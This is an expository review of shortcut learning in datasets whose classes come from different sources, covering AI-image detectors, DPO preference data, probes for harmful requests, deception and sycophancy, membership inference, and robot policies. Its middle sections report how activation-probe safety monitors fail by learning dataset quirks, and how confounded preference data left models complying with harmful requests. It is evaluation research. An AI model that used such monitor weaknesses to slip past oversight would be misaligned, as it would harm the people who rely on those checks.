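Re-encoding only one class can create a new signature. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used 169,751 photographs from product reviews, stored in the compressed format WebP, and 16,776 generated images stored as JPEG. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.09, the share of generated images. Their best model scored 0.9999, but this fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test images to WebP.

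The team first tried to fix this by converting only the generated images in the training data. The retrained model scored 0.9976 on test images converted in the same way, but caught only 24.7% of the generated images in their original format, because it had learned to recognise the team's conversion. The team then resized and converted the real and generated images in the same way, which raised the score on the original files from 0.68 to 0.89.

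That score alone proves little, because the first model had scored 0.9999 on the same files by recognising their format. A better test gave each image one of eight compression histories, chosen without regard to its label. On a set that was half generated images, the final model scored 0.977, and the model from the first repair scored 0.846.

Re-encoding all the images the same way still leaves traces of their earlier processing. A model given only 44 simple pixel measurements scored 0.71 on the re-encoded images, where guessing would score 0.25. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to the earlier compression, though the measurements could also pick up real traces of image generation.

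Sometimes nobody using a dataset knows that its images were compressed earlier. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) reports that the creators of LSUN compressed its photographs with WebP and then saved them as PNG files. Detectors trained on these files learned to treat WebP compression as a sign of a photograph, and leaving LSUN out of the training data reduced the problem. Rajan and Lee's remedy doesn't require knowing how the images were compressed. A detector's last layer multiplies each feature, which is never negative, by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "generated". They retrain this layer with every negative weight set to zero, so that no feature can count as evidence for a photograph. This can't help if the misleading trace is in the generated images.

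No method of equalising image size is neutral, either. Pandey compared two detectors on generated images and much larger photographs. The first detector caught 4.4 percentage points more of the generated images than the second when he shrank the photographs to the size of the generated images, but 9.7 points fewer when he cropped them instead.

Differences in subject matter also remain. Grommelt and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion learned from a different collection of photographs than the one in GenImage, so a detector may learn the style of each collection. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compared detectors trained on images generated from text prompts with detectors trained on images generated from the real photographs, which show the same scenes as those photographs. Training on images generated from the photographs raised balanced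 accuracy by about 20%, even though all the detectors had trained with varied JPEG compression.

Even these closely matched pairs differ in more than the traces that every generator leaves. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found that photographs rebuilt by part of an image generator differ from the originals in the strength of their finest detail. A detector can learn this difference, but that will help it recognize images from a new generator only if that generator changes fine detail in the same way.

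## Language-model datasets whose two classes came from different sources

Like collections of real and generated images, text datasets often take each class from a different source. For example, a developer may get good answers from one source and bad answers from another. Classifiers can tell even similarly filtered web corpora apart, so a model trained on such a dataset can often predict the label by recognizing the source. This problem has affected detectors of harmful requests, tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, and the data used to teach language models which answers to prefer.

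### Preferred answers from a stronger model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt *x* with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

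Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the rejected answer becomes less likely.

Before training, the two copies agree, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers are 200 tokens long. If the model makes every token of the preferred answer 13% more likely and every token of the rejected one 12% less likely, the loss drops below 0.01. A slight but consistent change of style can therefore bring the loss close to zero.

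Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of seven or eight billion parameters on answers to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote all the answers, and a reward model (a separate model that scores answers) picked the best and the worst. The team then gave each model 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the highest possible harm rating.

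| Model | GPT-4o's answers preferred, own rejected | Own answers for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 29% |

In the first dataset, author and label are completely confounded. In the second, both answers have the same author, so a model can't infer the label from the author.

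This comparison changes two things at once, though, because only the second dataset used a reward model to check which answer was better. Two other datasets from the same experiment are more alike, since both took their preferred answers from an existing collection in which people had compared answers from a small group of related models. When the rejected answers were the ones those people had rejected, the share of harmful responses averaged 26% over the six models. When the rejected answers were the models' own, it averaged 57%. The preferred answers came from the same collection, so the rejected ones must be responsible for the difference. However, nobody checked the models' own answers, and some may have been good, so wrong labels could explain part of it.

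### Whose style the model learned

The training loss hints at what went wrong. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and remained fairly high. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all preferred answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0, while on the self-generated pairs the scores overlapped.

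The fast drop in loss and the linear classifier's success would not be problems by themselves, since both would also occur if every preferred answer were a polite refusal and every rejected one a set of dangerous instructions. But a model that had learned that difference should refuse harmful requests, and most of these models complied with more than half of them. They probably learned to write more like GPT-4o and less like themselves.

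The team couldn't identify which features of style were responsible. Their starting dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with a model's own, gave 51% harmful responses. The figure was 49% when they equalised the average length of the answers, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

Five general benchmarks didn't reveal the fault. Each model's average score varied by at most two percentage points across all the methods of creating preference data, including the safest and the least safe.

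Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single feature of style predicts the label when one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones. If a share *p* of the first model's answers have the feature and a share *q* of the second's, a rule that uses only this feature picks the preferred answer with probability

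½ + ½ |p − q|.

For a yes/no feature, this is the same as the best accuracy for telling two sources apart, and it doesn't depend on how many pairs the dataset has. The overall shares can hide the problem. Suppose one model uses bold type in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the other does the reverse. If each model has equal numbers of maths and coding answers, bold type is equally common in the two models' answers overall, yet it predicts the label with 80% accuracy within each subject.

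Curci and colleagues tested the "delta learning hypothesis", which holds that developers can build preference data without a judge. They take two related models and always prefer the larger one's answer, because the difference in quality is enough to learn from. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, found that this method and a judge complemented each other. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, preference data written by many models and ranked by a judge raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average, even though the models in training ranked the answers in this data correctly far more often. A classifier that saw only formatting could tell the preferred from the rejected answers to maths problems with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

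They then drew the answers from nine models, still without a judge. This gave a better average score than single pairs for three of the four models they trained, but the scores remained well below those from the judged data. Variety among the models that wrote the answers therefore explains only part of the judged data's advantage.

In both papers, the worst results came when the model that wrote an answer determined its label, although the papers seem at first to disagree about whether using more models helps. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers from eleven models, so that any model's answers could be labeled best or worst, an average of 22% of responses were harmful, compared with 54% for the GPT-4o pairs and 14% for the self-generated ones.

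Larger datasets may help if they contain counterexamples. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that models trained to predict human preferences relied heavily on style at first, and less as the data and the models grew. Its data included pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. When formatting perfectly separates the responses of two models, the dataset has no such counterexamples, and adding more pairs from the same two models won't supply any.

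### Probes for harmful requests

A probe on a language model's internal activations can serve as a safety monitor that adds little compute, because it uses what the model has already computed for a prompt. Developers train the probe on harmful and harmless prompts, which usually come from different datasets.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven models. Each probe learned from one harmless dataset and one harmful one, and was over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two. The team then tried other datasets. These are the results for the largest model of each family, with Alpaca as the harmless training set and BeaverTailsEval as the harmful one:

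| Model | Accuracy on its own datasets | Harmful prompts detected, HarmBench | Harmful prompts detected, AdvBench | Harmless prompts flagged, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 17% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 13% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 36% | 12% |

With a different harmful training set, none of the seven probes detected more than 15.2% of the prompts in either outside dataset.

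The Gemma and Llama probes in the table flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, so they seem to have learned little about harm that applies beyond their training data. A threshold set too high would not explain this result, because a good probe with that threshold would miss harmful prompts but would also rarely flag harmless ones.

The team also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts of words and short phrases, without a language model. It was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, on held-out prompts from its training datasets. Probes on a language model's first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their own training datasets.

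A classifier based on word counts can score well on these datasets without understanding the requests, so the datasets can't measure whether a probe detects harm. This doesn't establish that the probes themselves count words. To test what the probes relied on, the team had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as harmful, which is much stronger evidence that they relied on something other than harm.

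When the team asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on both harmful and harmless datasets. The models could evidently recognise harm in these prompts, but training the probes on two datasets did not favour using that information over the difference between the datasets.

### Broader and better-matched training data

A probe is most likely to learn the source of its data instead of the task when each class comes from a single dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts by leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time, as Howard and colleagues did with hospitals. It also checks how each feature's weight changes as a result. A feature whose weight shrinks a lot or changes sign is probably a shortcut. One such shortcut is email formatting, which identifies prompts from a collection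 of company emails.

David and Fomin report in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) that classifiers in Fomin's earlier work had AUCs 8 to 16 points lower on a left-out dataset than in ordinary cross-validation. Shortcut features of this kind did not causally explain the gap. The classifiers may have used shortcuts that the features didn't capture, or the left-out datasets may have contained unfamiliar kinds of attack.

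Still, probes trained on many datasets can transfer well. David and Fomin used 13 benchmarks of attacks, unsafe requests and ordinary chat. In one analysis, the probes' AUC on sources left out of training was 0.93 for Llama, 0.96 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma. Adding an instruction to classify the prompt, and applying the probe after that instruction, raised Gemma's AUC to 0.93. Across the benchmarks, the instruction helped Llama and Gemma about as much when the classes were called A and B as when they were called malicious and benign. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

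Matching the two classes is a stronger control than adding datasets. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for deception on statements about facts. Each statement appeared twice as the model's answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, so its subject and wording couldn't reveal the label. The choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' AUCs, and the choice of instructions explained 70.6%.

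On ten outside datasets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 (range 0.374 to 0.984). Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice was based on the test results. Probes trained directly on the outside datasets had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Given the results for harmful prompts, such high scores are more a reason to suspect that these probes learned how the data was collected than a target for other probes.

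The matching also left one difference between the classes, the instruction, which predicts the label perfectly. A probe could therefore learn to recognise requests for the model to play a part. The standard probe did flag many innocent pieces of fiction.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used pairs of closely matched prompts with opposite labels. Classifiers that saw only words or sequences of characters had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad test set, but 0.535 to 0.567 on one set of matched pairs. When the training data also included matched pairs, text-only classifiers reached 0.865 to 0.955 on new pairs. On the first matched set, probes on three models did no better than these text-only classifiers. Matching removed the easy cues from the test, but the text still contained others that a classifier could learn.

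### Was this text in the training data?

Authors may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their books, and researchers may want to know whether a model's training data included the questions in a test. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict their training data slightly better than other text. To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data, called members, and texts that were not, called non-members.

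Many models have no public set of held-out texts, so researchers have often collected the non-members afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets made this way. For each, they built a "blind" classifier, which uses the text but not the model. Every classifier did better than the best published attack on its dataset. Some results are AUCs, and the others are the share of members found when the method wrongly flags 5% or 1% of non-members.

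| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
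| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Most often, the two classes differ because their texts come from different periods. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and its non-members are pages on events after the start of 2023. Checking only the latest date in each text finds 52.3% of the members at a 5% false alarm rate, and counting words finds nearly all of them. Even texts written a month apart can differ in vocabulary. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a deadline that month.

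Another cause is imperfect copying. The dataset built from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, used members and non-members originally published in the same period. But the library added the non-members to its website later, after changing the notice at the start of each book. Links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Even with this formatting removed, the blind classifier found 16.6% of the members at a 1% false alarm rate, close to the published attack's 18.8%.

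The last cause is that two sets can match on average and still differ in a few unusual items. In LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, the non-members' captions were translated into English, and then a subset was chosen that a classifier found hard to tell from the members. But a few of the members' captions contain characters that the translation program never produces. For example, a non-breaking space occurs in 0.3% of members and in no non-members. A rare cue like this hardly affects the average accuracy, but it identifies some members with near certainty, which raises the share of members detected at a 1% false alarm rate.

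Because blind classifiers succeed on these datasets, an attack's high score there is no evidence that it has detected anything about the model. Their success doesn't show, however, that the attacks relied on dates or formatting. Most of the blind classifiers also had an advantage over many attacks, because they learned from labelled members and non-members, which those attacks don't use.

### Members chosen at random

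Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers had split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a large text collection with an official test set. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues had earlier evaluated attacks on such models and found them barely better than chance. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the size of the training data, most of which the models saw only about once, and to the many near-duplicates that make the distinction between members and non-members less clear.

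Removing duplicates can reintroduce a difference between the training and test parts. Suppose the developer removes duplicates within the training part, but a researcher removes only the test documents that also occur in the training part. If a rare document occurs twice in the collection and both copies land in the test part, both stay, whereas the developer would have deleted one from the training part. The test part then contains repeated documents more often. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a word-count classifier reached AUCs of up to 0.86 on some splits processed in this way.

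Their solution uses the order of training. The developers of the Pythia models removed duplicates from the training data, shuffled it and saved copies of each model during training. For each copy, text used before it was saved is a member, and text used only afterward is a non-member. Because the shuffle determined the groups, they should differ only by chance. Four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance.

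In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members instead of splitting them at random. They chose members whose vocabulary resembled that of the non-members and, where possible, also matched dates and text quality. A word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, while the best attacks reached 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42.

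The 0.68 may partly reflect real traces of training, especially for curated maths problems, which were by far the easiest to detect. The 0.50 is weak evidence that the two classes were alike. It came from a classifier based on word counts, but the team had selected the members to make word frequencies similar, and most of the datasets had only a few hundred texts for the classifier to learn from. Other differences could remain, as they did in LAION-MI.

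If an attack scores near chance on a clean split, training may leave no trace, or the attack may fail to find it. To distinguish these possibilities, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before the rerun, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order apart from these replacements, so it showed what the model would have been like without them.

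On documents that the model saw once, attacks that used only the trained model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparing the trained model with the institute's version gave an AUC of 0.767, so training on these documents did have a detectable effect. At a 1% false alarm rate, this comparison found only 3.8% of members (documents that were in the training data). If one document in a hundred were a member, about 96% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Evidence about whole collections is much stronger. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data.

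Without the matched held-out partners, someone comparing the model with the institute's version could mistake the effect of training on similar papers for proof that a particular paper was included. The model predicted scientific papers better than the institute's version did, whether or not they were in its training data. Log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for papers outside the training data, and being in the training data added only another 0.023.

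### Baselines that can't see what is being measured

In all three settings, researchers would have found the fault early if they had trained a classifier without access to the thing supposedly being measured and checked how well it did.

| What a high score supposedly shows | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The model has learned which answers are better | A classifier that sees only the answers' formatting |
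| The probe reads the model's own assessment of harm | A word-count classifier on the prompts |
| The attack detects traces of training in the model | A classifier that reads the texts but never consults the model |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much a probe adds by subtracting the accuracy of the strongest text-only baseline from the probe's best accuracy. A probe with 90% accuracy adds only 4 points if the strongest baseline, a classifier using word counts, has 86%.

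Probes often outperform word counts by only a small margin. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two at detecting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For the model Gemma, word counts alone had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama, they were 0.03 to 0.08 below. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a probe trained on synthetic conversations did much better on outside datasets than a word-statistics classifier trained on the same conversations.

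A probe can beat a word-count baseline without having found the intended concept, because a language model's activations contain information about the text that word counts leave out, such as word order. A separate language model given the same text is a harder baseline to beat because it can use that information too.

How much probes outperform text-only classifiers also depends on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat these classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

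## Robot policies trained on data pooled from many laboratories

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images into movements. A generalist policy handles many tasks, so it usually takes a written instruction as well, such as "put the spoon on the towel". Developers train it to imitate demonstrations, which people record by steering a robot through each task. Recording is slow, so laboratories pool their demonstrations. Each laboratory has its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the look of a scene can reveal which task the robot is about to do.

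The largest open pool is Open X-Embodiment (OXE), in which O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. To train policies on this data, they used one camera view per dataset and described each movement with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for its opening. They didn't align the cameras or the coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers can make two robots move very differently.

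In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three OXE-trained policies in a simulator. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the pooled datasets. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in another dataset.

### Two bags and two cameras

Xing and colleagues reproduced the fault with a real robot arm. A tissue bag, a snack bag and a plate lay on a table, with one camera on the left and one on the right. They recorded 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks:

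| Instruction | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Put the tissue bag on the plate | 20 | 0 |
| Put the snack bag on the plate | 0 | 20 |

The snack bag and the tissue bag were both on the table in every recording, but each task was always recorded with its own camera. The team fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on these recordings. When they asked for the snack bag while using the left camera, the arm reached for the tissue bag.

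*APT* (2026) gives a short argument for why training doesn't prevent this. Let *v* be the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action, and let H(ℓ|v) be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, in bits. Ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable training loss by

H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

In the two-bag data, the image determines the instruction, so the right-hand side is 0 and the policy gains nothing from reading the instruction. If one demonstration in a hundred broke the pattern, the gain would still be at most 0.08 bits. The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and lose almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that a policy will.

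*LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy given no instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them. A good score on those tasks is therefore little evidence that a policy follows instructions.

### Measuring diversity and separation

Xing and colleagues examined 27 OXE datasets that developers commonly use. They turned the first image of each demonstration into an embedding of length 1 and defined a dataset's diversity as

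diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²),

where the average is over random pairs of embeddings *u* and *v* from that dataset. The constant *t* sets how close two images must be to count as similar. At *t* = 20, a pair at a distance of 0.1 contributes 0.82 and a pair at 0.7 almost nothing. If a dataset has ten equally common scenes that look nothing alike, one pair in ten matches, the average is about 0.1 and the diversity is about 10.

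Disparity uses the same formula, with *u* and *v* from different datasets. The ratio of disparity to diversity measures how fragmented the pool is. Two laboratories that filmed the same ten scenes would have a ratio of 1. If they had no scenes in common, hardly any pairs would match and the ratio would be very large.

The OXE datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, whose makers aimed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. How close the datasets were to each other depended on *t*, which sets how similar images must be to count as matches. Because most OXE datasets show an indoor tabletop, they were closer together than the image collections when loosely similar images counted, but farther apart when only near matches did. This kind of separation also lets a classifier identify which dataset an image came from. Only 165 of the 182,158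 tasks occur in more than one dataset.

### Why more laboratories may not help

To link these properties to shortcuts, Xing and colleagues let *u* be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the viewpoint. They assume that the two are independent within each laboratory and measure their correlation in the pool by

Ī = 2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)],

where I(u, v) is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Ī is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no task or viewpoint in common,

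Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each dataset. In the two-bag experiment, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each laboratory had four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, each of the four entropies would be 2 bits, C would be 8 and Ī would be 1/3.

Variety within laboratories weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. The viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, which rules out half of the tasks, so I(u, v) remains 1 bit however large C is.

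Adding laboratories of the same kind makes matters worse. With *m* laboratories, each with four tasks and four viewpoints of its own, the viewpoint reveals log₂ m bits about the task, and

Ī = log₂ m / (log₂ m + 2).

This rises from 1/3 with two laboratories to 2/3 with sixteen. Each added laboratory brings new tasks, but also a new background that identifies those tasks.

For datasets that do overlap, Xing and colleagues derive the bound

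Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K),

where K runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 when both datasets contain the same tasks and viewpoints. With full overlap the bound is 0, so the shortcut should vanish. But this holds only if either the tasks or the viewpoints occur in the same proportions in both datasets, a condition the proof leaves out. Suppose that 90% of one laboratory's demonstrations are of task A and 90% use the left camera, independently of each other, and that the other laboratory has the reverse. With 100 demonstrations from each, the pool contains:

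| | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 82 | 18 |
| Task B | 18 | 82 |

Both laboratories cover every task and every viewpoint, yet the camera viewpoint predicts the task 82% of the time because the pooled data form an unbalanced design. To break the shortcut, the laboratories would also need to have either the same mix of tasks or the same mix of viewpoints.

Reweighting can repair an unbalanced pool. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lies on top. Both motions were equally common in the training data, but horizontal pulls more often had a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the data with a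 method that traces failures back to the demonstrations responsible raised success to 84%. The two-bag data contains no demonstrations of the missing combinations, so reweighting cannot supply them.

### Changing one property at a time

Xing and colleagues tested the theory in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves a bowl onto a plate. The ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and each instruction names the starting place. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and trained a policy on both. They tested it on bowl positions from one sub-dataset with camera angles from the other.

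The experiments varied four things: the width of each range of angles, the distance between the two ranges, the number of bowl positions (one to five per sub-dataset), and whether the two sets of positions were intermixed or apart. They measured both success and a shortcut score. To assign the shortcut score, people watched videos of the trials and gave 1 if the arm clearly did the task paired with that viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

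They tested π0, a smaller policy called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions. Wider ranges and smaller gaps reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three, and success on the swapped combinations rose from zero. Reliance on the shortcut fell before the policies began to succeed, so a policy can stop using the shortcut and still fail. More bowl positions helped the two policies that take instructions but not Diffusion Policy.

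Adding camera viewpoints hurt performance when the viewpoints were tied to the task. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on the swapped combinations dropped to zero. A laboratory that moves its camera whenever it starts a new task creates the same problem within its own data.

These experiments show the direction of each effect better than its size. The team chose the camera angles to find the range where each policy switched from following the instruction to following the viewpoint, so the results don't show how much variety a real dataset needs.

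### Bridges and edited images

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies on the two-bag experiment. They recorded a third task, putting paper in a basket, with both cameras. Or they used an image generator to redraw every picture from the other camera's position. The scores are for the swapped combinations:

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 20% |
| With the third task | 0 | 75% |
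| With redrawn viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task worked even though the training data still never showed the tissue bag task from the right. With two possible tasks per camera, the camera no longer determined the action, so the policy had to use the instruction. The paper task connected two sources that had nothing else in common, as a reference sample measured in every batch does. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies is uncertain.

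A third remedy swaps objects between training images. Xing and colleagues recorded a banana task and a watermelon task, each with its own camera and background. Software then cut the target out of each picture, filled the gap, pasted the other fruit in its place as the new target, and put the original back elsewhere as a distraction. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25 on the real robot, and it also fell in simulation, where the original policy had scored the maximum of 1. The team measured only whether the policy went for the right object, not whether it finished the task.

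Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) edited images on a much larger scale in *OXE-AugE*. Four kinds of robot account for over 85% of OXE's real demonstrations, so the team replaced the robot in 16 of its datasets with up to nine others, producing over 4.4 million demonstrations. Fine-tuning on these raised average success on a real robot arm by 24% for the policy OpenVLA and 45% for π0. The quality of the edits matters, because images from an earlier method based on an image generator sometimes showed the gripper in the wrong place, and training on them lowered success by 27 to 30%. Replacing the robot breaks the link between robot and task but leaves the background, which may still reveal something about the task.

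### The same test on other policies

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with more policies. They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing, which uses adversarial training to make the task harder to infer from the image features. The table gives the results on swapped viewpoints, where "shortcut" is the share of trials in which the arm went for the wrong position.

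| Policy | Success | Shortcut | Success after scrubbing | Shortcut after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older image-and-text model | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |

The first three rows replicate Xing and colleagues' finding. SmolVLA is a partial exception, since it avoided the shortcut but still mostly failed. All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. On a real robot, however, SmolVLA followed the misleading cue in 27.5% of trials when both a cup's colour and a towel in the background had marked the task in training.

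Unlike the COVID-19 detectors, which had only the image, a robot policy also receives an instruction that specifies the task, so it doesn't need to get that information from the image. Linear probes could still recover the task from the image features after scrubbing, so the signature was still encoded, but the policy used it much less.

The scores after scrubbing are somewhat inflated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly by success on the swapped combinations. Scrubbing also failed in one of π0.5's three training runs, and π0.5's success rate on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

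In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in another policy, which never succeeded on swapped viewpoints and had a shortcut score of 0.73. They trained an encoder to give a clip the same embedding before and after changes of viewpoint, background or image quality. They then trained their policy to predict that embedding for the next few frames and base its actions on the prediction. The success rate rose to 58% and the shortcut score fell to 0.05.

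The edited clips alone don't seem to explain the gain. In a separate test with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, an ordinary policy trained on the same edited data succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the new method.

Swapping viewpoints can't reveal every way a policy might ignore the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a test that keeps the scene the same but asks for a different object. Three policies, including SmolVLA, still went to the location for the scene's original task. Others responded to the instruction but went to where the requested object had been in training, even when something else was there.

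### Pooling can still help

Pooling data can still be useful despite these problems. O'Neill and colleagues found that policies trained on several robots' data could outperform those trained on one robot's data alone. *Being-H0.5* (2026) reports that a single policy for several robots performed nearly as well as specialised ones. It also completed some tasks on a robot without any demonstrations of those tasks on that robot, though with low success rates. However, a policy that gains skill from other laboratories' data can still choose the wrong task when the scene contains misleading cues.

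Pooling data can also hurt performance for reasons other than shortcuts. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), training one policy on five sources lowered average success on real robots by 10.8 percentage points, apparently because the robots' bodies require different movements.

*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) examined transfer to new camera positions and transfer to new grippers separately. More varied data steadily improved transfer to new camera positions but hardly improved transfer to new grippers (42% to 44%). Matched data, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects in a similar way, did help with new grippers. Compared with training on OXE alone, adding matched demonstrations raised success by an average of 19% in simulation and 22.5% on real robots.

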